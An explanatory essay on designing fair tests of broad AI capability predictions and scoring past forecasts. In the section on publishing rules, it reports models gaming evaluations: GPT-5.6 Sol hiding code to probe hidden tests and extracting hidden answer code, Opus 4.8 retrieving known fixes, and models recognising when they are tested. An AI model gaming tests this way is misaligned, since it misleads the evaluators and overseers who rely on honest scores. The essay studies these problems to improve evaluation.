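An AI's time horizon alone doesn't show how its reliability compares with people's, because METR measures a task's length using only the successful human attempts. Suppose that ten engineers attempt a task and six finish it, in an average of eight hours. METR counts this as an 8-hour task. An AI with an 8-hour horizon completes such tasks half the time, slightly less often than the engineers' 60%. If all ten engineers had finished, again in an average of eight hours, the task's length and the AI's horizon would be the same, but the AI would be far less reliable than the engineers.

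Like other pass-or-fail scores, a time horizon doesn't measure quality beyond the task's requirements. It doesn't measure the AI's speed either, although METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The choice of people also affects the unit of measurement. METR's professionals come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. If a more typical group took twice as long, every horizon would double without any change in the AI or in its rank.

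Nor does the Rosetta Stone scale supply the missing conversion. Ho and colleagues found that an AI model's capability predicts its horizon fairly well:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

For GPT-5, the formula gives a time horizon of about three hours, reasonably close to METR's estimate at the time. For the lab's domain expert, who scores 2.54, it gives two hours, although experts in any field routinely finish tasks that take much longer. The formula describes how two measures rise together in AI models, but people have a different mix of strengths. Finding an AI's percentile among people still requires testing people on the same tasks.

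## Running the test and reaching a verdict

The tester now has a written question, a weighted list of tasks, a human level and chosen test suites. Eight steps remain: publish the rules, freeze the model and harness, set the budget and number of attempts, keep the tasks private, grade the work blind, audit the tasks, combine the results, and apply a decision rule. In recent AI tests, a single choice at one step has moved a score by more than 20 points, which is enough to reverse a verdict about "most" tasks.

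### Publish the rules, including one for cheating

The tester should publish the rules, with a date, before the first run. The rules need to cover cheating by the AI. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often exploit loopholes in tests and recognise when they are being tested.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It counts as cheating any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same harness, and the result depended almost entirely on how it treated those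 attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for tasks on which it stole the answer.

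The best rule is to close the loophole and have the model redo the task. If that's impossible, the tester should count the attempt as a failure and also publish the score under the other two treatments. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the instructions should state which methods are off limits, in the same words for the AI and the people in the baseline.

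The tester also needs the right to publish an unwelcome result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. A tester can avoid this problem by buying access like any other customer.

### Freeze the model and the harness

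ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. Its score reflects how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports top scores for the same model of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, both published on the same day in September 2026. If a prediction had required 80%, the verdict would have depended on which harness was used.

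The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same plain interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations to fit in its memory. In this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness.

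OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company switched on the same two features. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness had also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI ran this test itself and benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

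ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and because a future AGI should, in its view, be able to solve the games that way. For a dated prediction, the provider's harness is usually the better choice because the test should measure what AI on sale can do. Customers get that AI with its memory features switched on, whereas the Standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each step.

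The AI and the people in the baseline should still have the same tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built its own maze solvers. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, including in TNW's own coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses. Even one organisation's scores may not be comparable over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports a significant upgrade to its harness for that programming benchmark in February 2026. A tester who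 plans an early run and a final run should therefore use the saved harness for both, and add a second result if a better harness has appeared.

### Set the budget and the number of attempts

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at "low" effort and 62.7% at "max". It scored 35.2% with no reasoning, so more effort doesn't always help. The best setting was also the cheapest, at about $26,000 for the whole run, compared with nearly $50,000 for "none". A tester can't reliably guess the best setting, so they should choose it on practice tasks before the real run. Running all six settings on the real tasks and reporting the highest score would give the AI six chances at the test.

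Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If an AI has the same probability *p* of solving every problem, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An AI that succeeds 30% of the time would solve 83% of problems at least once in five attempts if each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success. Real gains tend to be smaller because a model often solves the same problems again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six (13%) in each run and eight (17%) over both, compared with the 23% expected if the runs were independent. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported that GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems over ten runs, the same share as the headline score of the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro.

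For professional work, the main result should be the average score over single attempts, because a client who receives ten contracts, one of them good, still has to find the good one. If the AI system chooses one of ten attempts to submit without seeing the scores, that counts as a single attempt, but its cost includes all ten.

A fixed budget makes the limit explicit. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model $300 per problem to settle the same 68 open questions from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra settled two, or 3%. The rules also have to cover what happens when an AI reaches its limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a hard limit of 1 million tokens (short pieces of text). After 660,000 tokens, the model has to submit an answer in its next message, so it is less likely to score zero merely because it ran out of tokens.

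### Keep the tasks private

Contamination occurs when a model has already encountered a test's tasks or answers, usually in its training data. The model then scores higher on the test than on new work of the same kind. Margondai and colleagues cite one sign of contamination in programming benchmarks. Given only the description of a bug, models name the faulty file far more often when the bug comes from a project used in the benchmark than when it comes from another.

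SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 faults that programmers fixed in public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about these tasks. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification code.

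Such knowledge can let a model pass tasks that would otherwise be nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth about six percentage points. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

A model can also find the answer during the test. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a study by Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder suite of the same type, 63% of the successes of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 came from retrieving the known fix. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog post, gives the scores: 87.1% with access to the answers and 73.0% after Cursor sealed the projects' histories and restricted the internet. Counting every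 retrieval as a failure would have given

87.1% × 0.37 = 32%.

The model could evidently pass many of these tasks without looking up the fix, although it may have remembered some of the answers. The 32% would therefore have been at least as misleading as the 87.1%, which supports the rule of closing the loophole and rerunning the task. The exact share of retrievals is uncertain because Cursor sells a competing model and used an AI agent to identify them. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis also found models copying solutions and dropped the suite from its rankings.

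Some copies of a test suite may be less protected than others against models looking up the answers. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says the Center hid each project's history and blocked the websites that host the fixes. It warns that the official copies on one testing platform may lack these safeguards, and that the safeguards themselves may be incomplete.

The rules should forbid looking up the test's own answers but allow any other source a professional could use. While solving one FrontierMath problem, GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that made much of the intended work unnecessary. Epoch AI allows web searches, and a good mathematician would have used the paper too.

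A tester can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on tasks its developer has seen with its scores on tasks the developer hasn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in its hardest tier, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those 28 problems and 50% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. If OpenAI's access had inflated the scores, both models should have done better on the 28 problems than on the held-back ones. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did score higher on the problems OpenAI had access to, at 52% against 42%, but Epoch AI found neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference statistically significant. The held-back problems may also differ in difficulty from the others, so a tester should divide tasks between the two sets at random.

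The safest tasks come from finished, unpublished work. Even these stop being fully private after the first run, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the developer the tasks. A separate set should therefore stay unused until the final run.

### Grade the work blind

Graders shouldn't know which work came from the AI, and each should reach a decision before hearing anyone else's. They will still disagree. Because two graders would sometimes agree by luck, researchers often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

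kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Human judges on GDPval agreed 71% of the time. If each judge preferred the AI's version in half the comparisons and there were no ties, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Kappa would then be (0.71 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.42, which would put the judges less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

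This also gives a rough error rate for each judge. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that judges make mistakes independently, at the same rate *e*. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.71,

and *e* is about 18%. A majority of three such judges would be wrong about 8% of the time, and a majority of five about 4%. Real judges share some biases, such as a liking for polished formatting, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

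With one judge per task, an 18% error rate pulls every score about a third of the way towards 50%. An AI that actually reaches the standard on 70% of tasks would score about 63%, and one that reaches it on 20% would score about 31%. If "most" means more than half, poor grading makes clear results look close. Margondai and colleagues consider GDPval's upward trend more reliable than the level of its scores, partly because its blind graders had limited agreement. That seems right, since judges who err at a steady rate can understate an improvement but are unlikely to produce a false one.

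Automatic graders make mistakes too. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one problem, worth about two percentage points, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch could correct the earlier results because it had kept the models' answers. Testers should likewise save all the work that both people and AI produce.

### Audit the tasks

A faulty task can reject correct work or accept bad work. Before SWE-bench Verified was released in 2024, three experts checked each problem. OpenAI later had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions didn't mention, and others checked for features that the instructions didn't include. Those 82 tasks are 16% of the suite, so a model with no inside knowledge of the tests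 could hardly score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent shortfall in AI performance came from faulty tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. The detailed review covered only the flagged tasks, so some of the others may also be broken.

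The best models scored 80.3% on this suite. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the working tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, and models may have passed others by recalling or retrieving the fix.

Correcting FrontierMath also had a large effect. Epoch AI once estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems had errors, and it put the figure at 7% in the original release. In June 2026, after a full audit, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across models while their ranking stayed similar. The old version was therefore useful for comparing models, but using it to test a prediction that required a fixed score could have led to the wrong verdict.

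Auditors should check the tasks an AI passed as well as those it failed, as with reviews of automatic scores. If an AI passes 48 of 100 tasks, removing ten faulty tasks that it failed raises its score to 53%, while removing ten tasks with lax grading that it passed lowers it to 42%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at tasks its model often failed, so it was much more likely to find faults that had lowered scores than faults that had raised them.

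The auditors shouldn't know which tasks the AI passed, and they should finish before anyone calculates the total score. They should recheck any task that every professional in the human baseline failed. If they change a task, both the AI and the professionals need a new score on it.

### Combine the results

In an invented example, someone predicts that AI will reach the top-20% level on most digital tasks by a certain date. "Most" means more than half. To test the prediction, a system attempts 60 tasks in each of five groups of work. The tester has set each group's weight in advance, based on working hours.

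| Group of work | Weight | Tasks at top-20% level | Share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 30% | 42 of 60 | 70% | 21.00 points |
| Finance | 25% | 33 of 60 | 55% | 13.75 points |
| Management | 20% | 24 of 60 | 40% | 8.00 points |
| Computing | 15% | 36 of 60 | 60% | 9.00 points |
| Law | 10% | 12 of 60 | 20% | 2.00 points |
| Total | 100% | 147 of 300 | 49% unweighted | 53.75 points |

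The weighted share is 53.75%, just over half. But suppose these groups cover only four-fifths of digital work, and the tester found no suitable tasks for the rest, such as negotiation and work inside private company systems. The tested work then contributes 0.8 × 53.75 = 43 points. The AI's true share could be anywhere from 43%, if it would fail all the untested work, to 43 + 20 = 63%, if it would pass all of it. Because that range includes 50%, the result doesn't show whether the AI can do "most" digital tasks.

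**Sampling error** widens the range, because another 60 tasks from each group would have given slightly different results. For random samples, the standard error of the weighted share is

√(w₁² × p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + … + w₅² × p₅ × (1 − p₅) ÷ n₅),

where w is a group's weight, p is its share and n is its number of tasks. Here the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 5.7 points on either side, from 48.0% to 59.5%. The test therefore couldn't establish "most" even for the work it covered.

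With the untested fifth included, the range becomes

0.8 × 48.0% = 38% to 0.8 × 59.5% + 20% = 68%.

Running the AI several times on the same 300 tasks would show how consistent it is, but it wouldn't remove the error from the choice of tasks. Near-copies of one task also add less information than the formula assumes. The human threshold has its own margin of error, so the tester should repeat the calculation with the threshold at each end of its range.

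### True, false or not shown

The decision rule compares the full range with the share that the prediction requires. For "most", it has three outcomes:

- **True:** the lower end is above 50%, with all untested work counted as failed.
- **False:** the upper end is at or below 50%, with all untested work counted as passed.
- **Not shown:** anything else.

The invented system's range of 38% to 68% gives a verdict of "not shown", so the speaker can't cite the 53.75% as success, nor can a critic count the missing fifth as failure.

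Under this rule, untested work makes both verdicts harder to reach. If a fifth of the work is untested, a "true" verdict requires the AI to match top human performance on more than 62.5% of the rest, and a "false" verdict requires it to do so on 37.5% or less, even before allowing for sampling error. If half of the work is untested, a "true" verdict is impossible.

An AI is unlikely to pass or fail every untested task, so a tester could replace these extremes with a more realistic assumption. If the untested work resembles the tested work, the estimate stays at 53.75%. However, AI may well do worse at the kinds of work that suites tend to leave out. If the untested pass rate is anywhere between zero and the tested rate, the estimate ranges from 43% to 53.75%, and the verdict stays the same. Such assumptions are useful in a commentary on the result, but they shouldn't decide the verdict unless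 the rules included them from the start.

Stricter wording can make a prediction easier to settle. The strict version of Suleyman's prediction sets a 90% minimum for every occupation. If the 60 law tasks were a fair sample of a lawyer's work, passing only 12 of them would make that version false, whatever the results in the other groups.

### Evidence that would decide the case

More tasks from the same five groups would not settle the invented case. About 140 per group would bring the lower end of the interval for tested work just above 50%, but the untested fifth would still leave a range of at least 43% to 63%. The tester should spend the next money on that fifth. The AI needs to pass more than

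(50 − 43) ÷ 20 = 35%

of it for the overall share to exceed half.

Sixty new tasks might not be enough. If the AI passed 36 of them (60%), the overall estimate would be 55%, with an interval from 49.8% to 60.2%, and the verdict would still be "not shown". With 120 tasks in each of six groups, and the same pass rates in the first five, the results would be:

| Pass rate on the sixth group | Overall share | 95% interval | Verdict |
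|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 51.3% to 58.7% | true |
| 35% | 50% | 46.3% to 53.7% | not shown |
| 15% | 46% | 42.5% to 49.5% | false |

New evidence must still come from systems that met the deadline, so a later AI that passes everything doesn't make the prediction true. The tester also has to choose the number of extra tasks before seeing their results, because someone who keeps adding tasks until the range clears 50% will eventually get a verdict by luck. If the range still includes 50% when the evidence period ends, the final verdict is "not shown". Bettors need to agree in advance what happens to the money in that case.

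## How sweeping predictions have fared at their date

Several predictions as broad as Suleyman's and Musk's have already reached their deadlines. The closest precedent comes from Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. In spring 2023 he predicted that by the end of 2025 neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI models, would beat "any human" at "any computer task a typical white-collar worker can do in 10 minutes". In January 2026 the judge of a public forecasting market ruled that this hadn't happened.

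### What Ngo predicted

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) defines a "t-AGI" as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t to do the task. A trivia question takes about a second, an exam about an hour, and a plan such as founding a startup about a month. Ngo judged that the AI of 2023 was a one-second AGI, close to a one-minute AGI, and a couple of years away from a one-hour AGI.

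His prediction for 2025 requires much more than a 10-minute AGI, because it replaces "most" experts and tasks with "any". A version with "most" would have had a fair chance of coming true. GPT-5.2, which came out shortly before the deadline, won or tied 71% of GDPval comparisons with experienced professionals, on tasks that take people hours.

Ngo seems to have judged the pace of progress well. In reply to a reader, he made a "very haphazard" guess that the length of tasks AI can handle would grow tenfold every 18 months, or double about every 5.4 months. That falls between METR's first figure of about seven months and the most recently reported figure of 3.6 months. The comparison is loose because those figures mostly concern software. Still, the word "any" probably hurt his prediction more than his view of the pace did.

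One reader understood him to give each of ten predictions a probability above 50%. Someone who is 55% sure of each should expect four or five of the ten to fail, so this failure alone is weak evidence against his judgement. His own estimates were mostly closer to two years, but he allowed 2.75 years because other people would apply different standards.

Readers also disagreed about what "any human" meant. One asked whether it meant everyone or a person picked at random, and another answered that it usually means each person individually, a much higher standard. Ngo's note on a different prediction in the list, about writing plans, suggests a third reading, in which the AI has to beat any one person across a wide range of fields, but not the best person in each. On that reading, an AI could lose to a tax specialist on tax and still beat that person overall.

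### Wildeford's market

Peter Wildeford, a highly ranked forecaster, turned the prediction into a Manifold market, *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*. People would propose counterexamples, and Wildeford alone would judge them in January 2026 after allowing 48 hours of discussion. Any Manifold user counted as a typical white-collar worker, unless they had a skill that Wildeford wouldn't expect more than 10% of users to have. He promised not to trade, because the result depended on his judgement. He expected to count only public models, and warned that the answer could therefore be NO even if Ngo was technically right.

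The market's first title seemed to be about whether AI would beat people at any one such task, a far easier test. Wildeford changed it after a trader complained. The new title still differs from Ngo's claim because it compares AI with "typical white-collar workers" instead of any human, which is easier, and omits the 10-minute limit, which makes the claim sound harder. The description below the title kept Ngo's wording.

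Traders used examples to test which tasks would count. Scheduling a meeting by email and finding data on deaths by age in Cambodia would count as computer tasks, but impersonating an employee on a video call would not. One programmer described a small change to his company's software that had taken him five to ten minutes and required knowledge of its code. That would count too, so the market covered some tasks that depend on private context, which many task suites leave out.

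The market price was 25% in January 2025, according to Manifold, and 14% in August. Wildeford resolved it NO on 17 January 2026.

That verdict is easy to defend. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was among the best public models at the deadline. On the curve METR fitted to its results, its chance of completing a 10-minute software task was

1 ÷ (1 + (10 ÷ 289)^0.58) = 88%,

where 289 minutes is its 50% time horizon. It would therefore fail about one such task in eight. On OSWorld's very short tasks, the best score for 2025 was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

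Even a much more reliable AI would probably have lost. If it succeeds at 99% of tasks and traders propose 100 unrelated ones, its chance of completing them all is

0.99^100 = 37%.

An "any task" prediction is easy to refute but almost impossible to confirm. One verified failure is enough to refute it, without task weights or a rule for untested work. But the ruling would be NO whether AI could do 40% of the tasks or 99%, so Wildeford's ruling is very little help in judging how close Ngo came.

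### A stricter market and a narrower one

Nathan Young opened another Manifold market with a title closer to Ngo's words, *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks*. It stood at 41% in September 2024, with only 26 traders. In the comments, traders easily found silly counterexamples to a literal "any". One pointed out that no AI could beat the US president at typing a best guess of the president's location, and another suggested the task of rating an advanced AI model's output. Question writers can exclude most such cases by counting only tasks that employers pay for and giving the AI the same information as the person.

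The traders on Manifold also disagreed about what "typical" meant. One argued that a typical worker can hardly add up a list of numbers in Excel, so the prediction would cover only easy tasks. Another replied that the word only helps select the task, and that the AI must then beat every human at it. The second reading fits Ngo's sentence better. A task can be easy for most people and still have a few experts who do it extremely well.

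Ngo also predicted that, by the same date, AI would do better than most peer reviewers, the researchers who assess scientific papers before publication. Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* gave this claim a 73% chance in August 2025, when Wildeford's market was at 14%. The peer-review claim covers only one task and requires an ordinary level of skill, which probably explains most of the difference. The market's creator planned to settle it by asking Ngo whether his own prediction had come true.

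### Simon, Musk and Amodei

Much older predictions have failed too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. No machine in 1985 could do the whole job of a secretary or a plumber. This failure is weak evidence about 2027 because the technology was so different, but it shows that a leading researcher can be wrong by decades about his own field.

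Musk has made a series of sweeping predictions since 2023:

| Date of prediction | What AI would do | Due |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology | November 2026 |
| March 2024 | be "smarter than any single human" | end of 2025 |
| April 2024 | be smarter than the smartest human | 2025, or "within two years" |
| 2025 | be "smarter than any human at anything" | end of 2026 |
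| August 2026 | do "anything digital" at a superhuman level | end of 2027 |

The Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024) quotes the March 2024 post, which included the word "probably". Musk repeated the idea in April in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's wealth fund. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes him as saying "around the end of next year", while BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes him as saying "probably next year, within two years". The second quotation extends the deadline to April 2026, which has also passed.

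Jessica Taylor, who collects and scores AI predictions every year, rates the March claim "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, but adds that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to evaluate. If "smarter than any single human" means better than every person at every mental task, it was clearly false, since professionals still won some GDPval comparisons in their own fields. If it means broader ability than any one person has, the answer is much less clear, since no single freelancer could do all the architecture, music and game projects in the Remote Labor Index. Musk didn't specify which he meant, so a strict judge would call the claim too vague to score.

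The November 2023 claim is even harder to score. Musk joined his three examples with "or", so one of them may be enough, and "new technology" could cover almost anything AI helps to design. The comparison with Rowling needs a literary judge, as do the prize-calibre tasks in the Marcus and Brundage bet. Taylor's *2023 in AI predictions* lists another claim due that month that is much easier to score. Siqi Chen wrote that within three years "you will either be dead or have a god as a servant", which has not come true for most people.

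A reader commenting under *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that such dates keep getting pushed back, noting that Musk has said nearly every year since 2015 that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away. That record is a good reason to distrust his dates but weak evidence about AI, because someone who predicts "next year" every year will be wrong until the year it happens.

The same comment accuses Amodei of moving his date for something like AGI. In 2023 he expected it in two to three years, and 20 months later he still expected it in two to three years. But in 2023 he meant a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person after an hour or so of conversation, while in 2025 he meant AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. The later claim is much stronger, so a tester should score the two separately before concluding that one forecast slipped.

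In March 2025 Amodei also predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. Taylor scores this prediction as "false in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines of code as a measure. Amodei has since said that the prediction came true inside Anthropic.

The dispute is about whose code he meant and what share of the work the lines represent. Suppose that AI writes 9,000 of a company's 10,000 new lines, but that writing code used to take only 30% of its programmers' time. The rest went on deciding what to build, testing and talking to colleagues. The AI has then taken over at most

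90% × 30% = 27%

of the work. Both sides could accept these figures and still disagree about the prediction. "The code", without a company's name, most naturally means code in general, and on that reading Taylor's verdict seems right. But Amodei spoke of writing code, so a scorer shouldn't count the prediction as a failed claim that AI would replace programmers.

The Manifold market *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* avoided part of this problem by covering a junior programmer's whole job. It required AI to take a written request and carry it through editing, testing, submitting the change and discussing it with managers. The market resolved NO on 6 January 2026, but a clarification in March 2025 had ruled out counting the models available at resolution as full replacements for entry-level coders, which seems to have decided part of the question in advance.

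### Predictions due on 31 December 2026

Taylor's 2025 review lists several sweeping predictions with a deadline of the end of 2026. Musk said digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", would come in 2026 "for sure" if it didn't come in 2025. Emad Mostaque, the former head of the image-generation company Stability AI, wrote that AI would probably be able to do any job "on the other side of a screen" better, faster and cheaper. David Patterson saw "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by then, which he defined as AI capable of doing all jobs. Suleyman said we would "basically have" AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the same date. Musk has also predicted "digital human emulation", roughly AI that can do whatever a person with a computer can, by the end of 2026.

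In late November 2026, about five weeks before the deadline, the evidence was strongly against all of these claims. The best agents still failed more than half of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam and most of those in MBABench. They had also failed most projects in the Remote Labor Index, the most direct test of Mostaque's claim. AI is already faster and cheaper on many tasks, but Mostaque predicted it would also be better, and at any job.

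*Hurtling through 2026*, a separate check of forecasts in mid-2026, gives another counterexample. The forecaster had predicted that AI would be able to turn a one-paragraph request into either a text adventure as good as the acclaimed *Counterfeit Monkey*, with at least ten hours of play, or an excellent visual novel. The forecaster asked two AI models, Sol and Fable, whether any system had done this, and both answered no. The standard depends on the forecaster's taste, and AI models are questionable judges of AI, although here their answers went against it.

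A model released in December could in theory make the predictions come true, but it would have to pass practically everything, and current models fail most of these suites. Suleyman's claim can't come true literally, because no test lasts forever. If "infinitely long" means only "very long", the reported working-week horizon in software gives his claim some support, but only for tasks whose results a program can check.

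If these claims fail, they shouldn't count equally against the people who made them. Mostaque wrote "probably", which allows some chance of being wrong. Patterson allowed none, and Musk's "for sure" allowed very little.

The exact rules also matter in Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*, a market on whether AI will surpass all living humans at coding by January 2027. Its creator explained that an AI would have to replace any human developer in all technical work, including setting priorities and monitoring live systems but excluding AI research. A trader thought this was the right standard but said the original criteria had implied something different. Anyone who had already traded on the easier reading had effectively bet on another question. The creator agreed to clarify the criteria.

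### What Taylor's reviews can show

In her 2025 review, Taylor scored 12 predictions about that year. One was correct, one was partly correct, and the other ten were false, mostly false or likely false. Nine of those ten expected too much of AI. The errors varied in size. One forecaster expected a model as good as OpenAI's o3 to run on a certain amount of memory by September 2025, and was off by about three months. Another expected the agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

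Gary Marcus, a sceptic, made the one fully correct prediction, that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025. Taylor thought AI could perhaps do one of the tasks.

Taylor warns that her sample is biased, so the nine-to-one ratio of overestimates to underestimates is weaker evidence that people overestimate AI than it appears. She collects predictions she happens to see and prefers specific ones about the near future. People who make striking predictions about next year are more likely to expect impressive AI than people who say nothing.

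Suppose 100 people guess when AI will pass some test. Twenty say by 2025, sixty say between 2026 and 2030, and twenty say later. AI passes in 2028, so the group as a whole was about right. But a reviewer who scores every prediction that falls due in 2025 will find 20 predictions, all too optimistic. The reviewer could get the same result if the whole group had been far too optimistic, so expired predictions alone aren't enough to judge the group.

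One reader complained that Taylor's 2023 list contained few predictions of slow progress, and Taylor replied that slow progress seemed to her the default assumption. She added several sceptical forecasts, including one from Ted Sanders that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. A forecast like that can be wrong as soon as such a system appears, but nobody can confirm it until 2043. In the meantime, optimists will accumulate failed predictions with short deadlines while Sanders's forecast remains unresolved.

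To review predictions more fairly, researchers would choose the forecasters first, ask them all the same questions, and score every answer. Even then, the answers wouldn't be independent, because a single unexpected advance could make many sceptical predictions fail at once.

Taylor's list for 2026 also includes an optimistic prediction that has probably come true. Julian Schrittwieser expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, although that estimate was very uncertain. Schrittwieser gave no success rate, and requiring one above 50% could change the verdict. Even so, his prediction did much better than the sweeping ones due in the same year. It specified a measurable length of work and didn't require AI to do every job.

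### Sceptical predictions that failed

One of Taylor's ten false predictions was her own, and it underestimated AI. In July 2023, she suggested that AI would still fail at word puzzles that are easy for people, such as writing 20 words with certain repetitions.

A discussion under Taylor's 2023 review led to a more precise prediction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected models to solve grid puzzles soon. Taylor wrote eight problems about arranging coloured stones in a grid and kept seven of them private. She predicted that the best language model would probably not solve four of the eight by the end of 2024. Christiano gave a 70% chance that AI would solve a similar puzzle by then. OpenAI's o1 solved seven of the eight when Taylor tested it.

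She had said in advance that if she lost, she might conclude that short-term progress was about 1.6 times as fast as she had thought, but that losing wouldn't greatly affect her view of AGI. That is sensible, since the puzzles are much narrower than the work any sweeping prediction covers.

Christiano was too sceptical about mathematics. According to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he gave less than an 8% chance that AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about AI, gave more than 16%. AI models reached gold that year, though all of them failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. In 2026 several systems got perfect scores. Events given an 8% chance should happen about once in 12 tries, so one miss doesn't show that Christiano reasoned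 badly. Yudkowsky deserves more credit for the higher number, but he also thought AI would probably fail.

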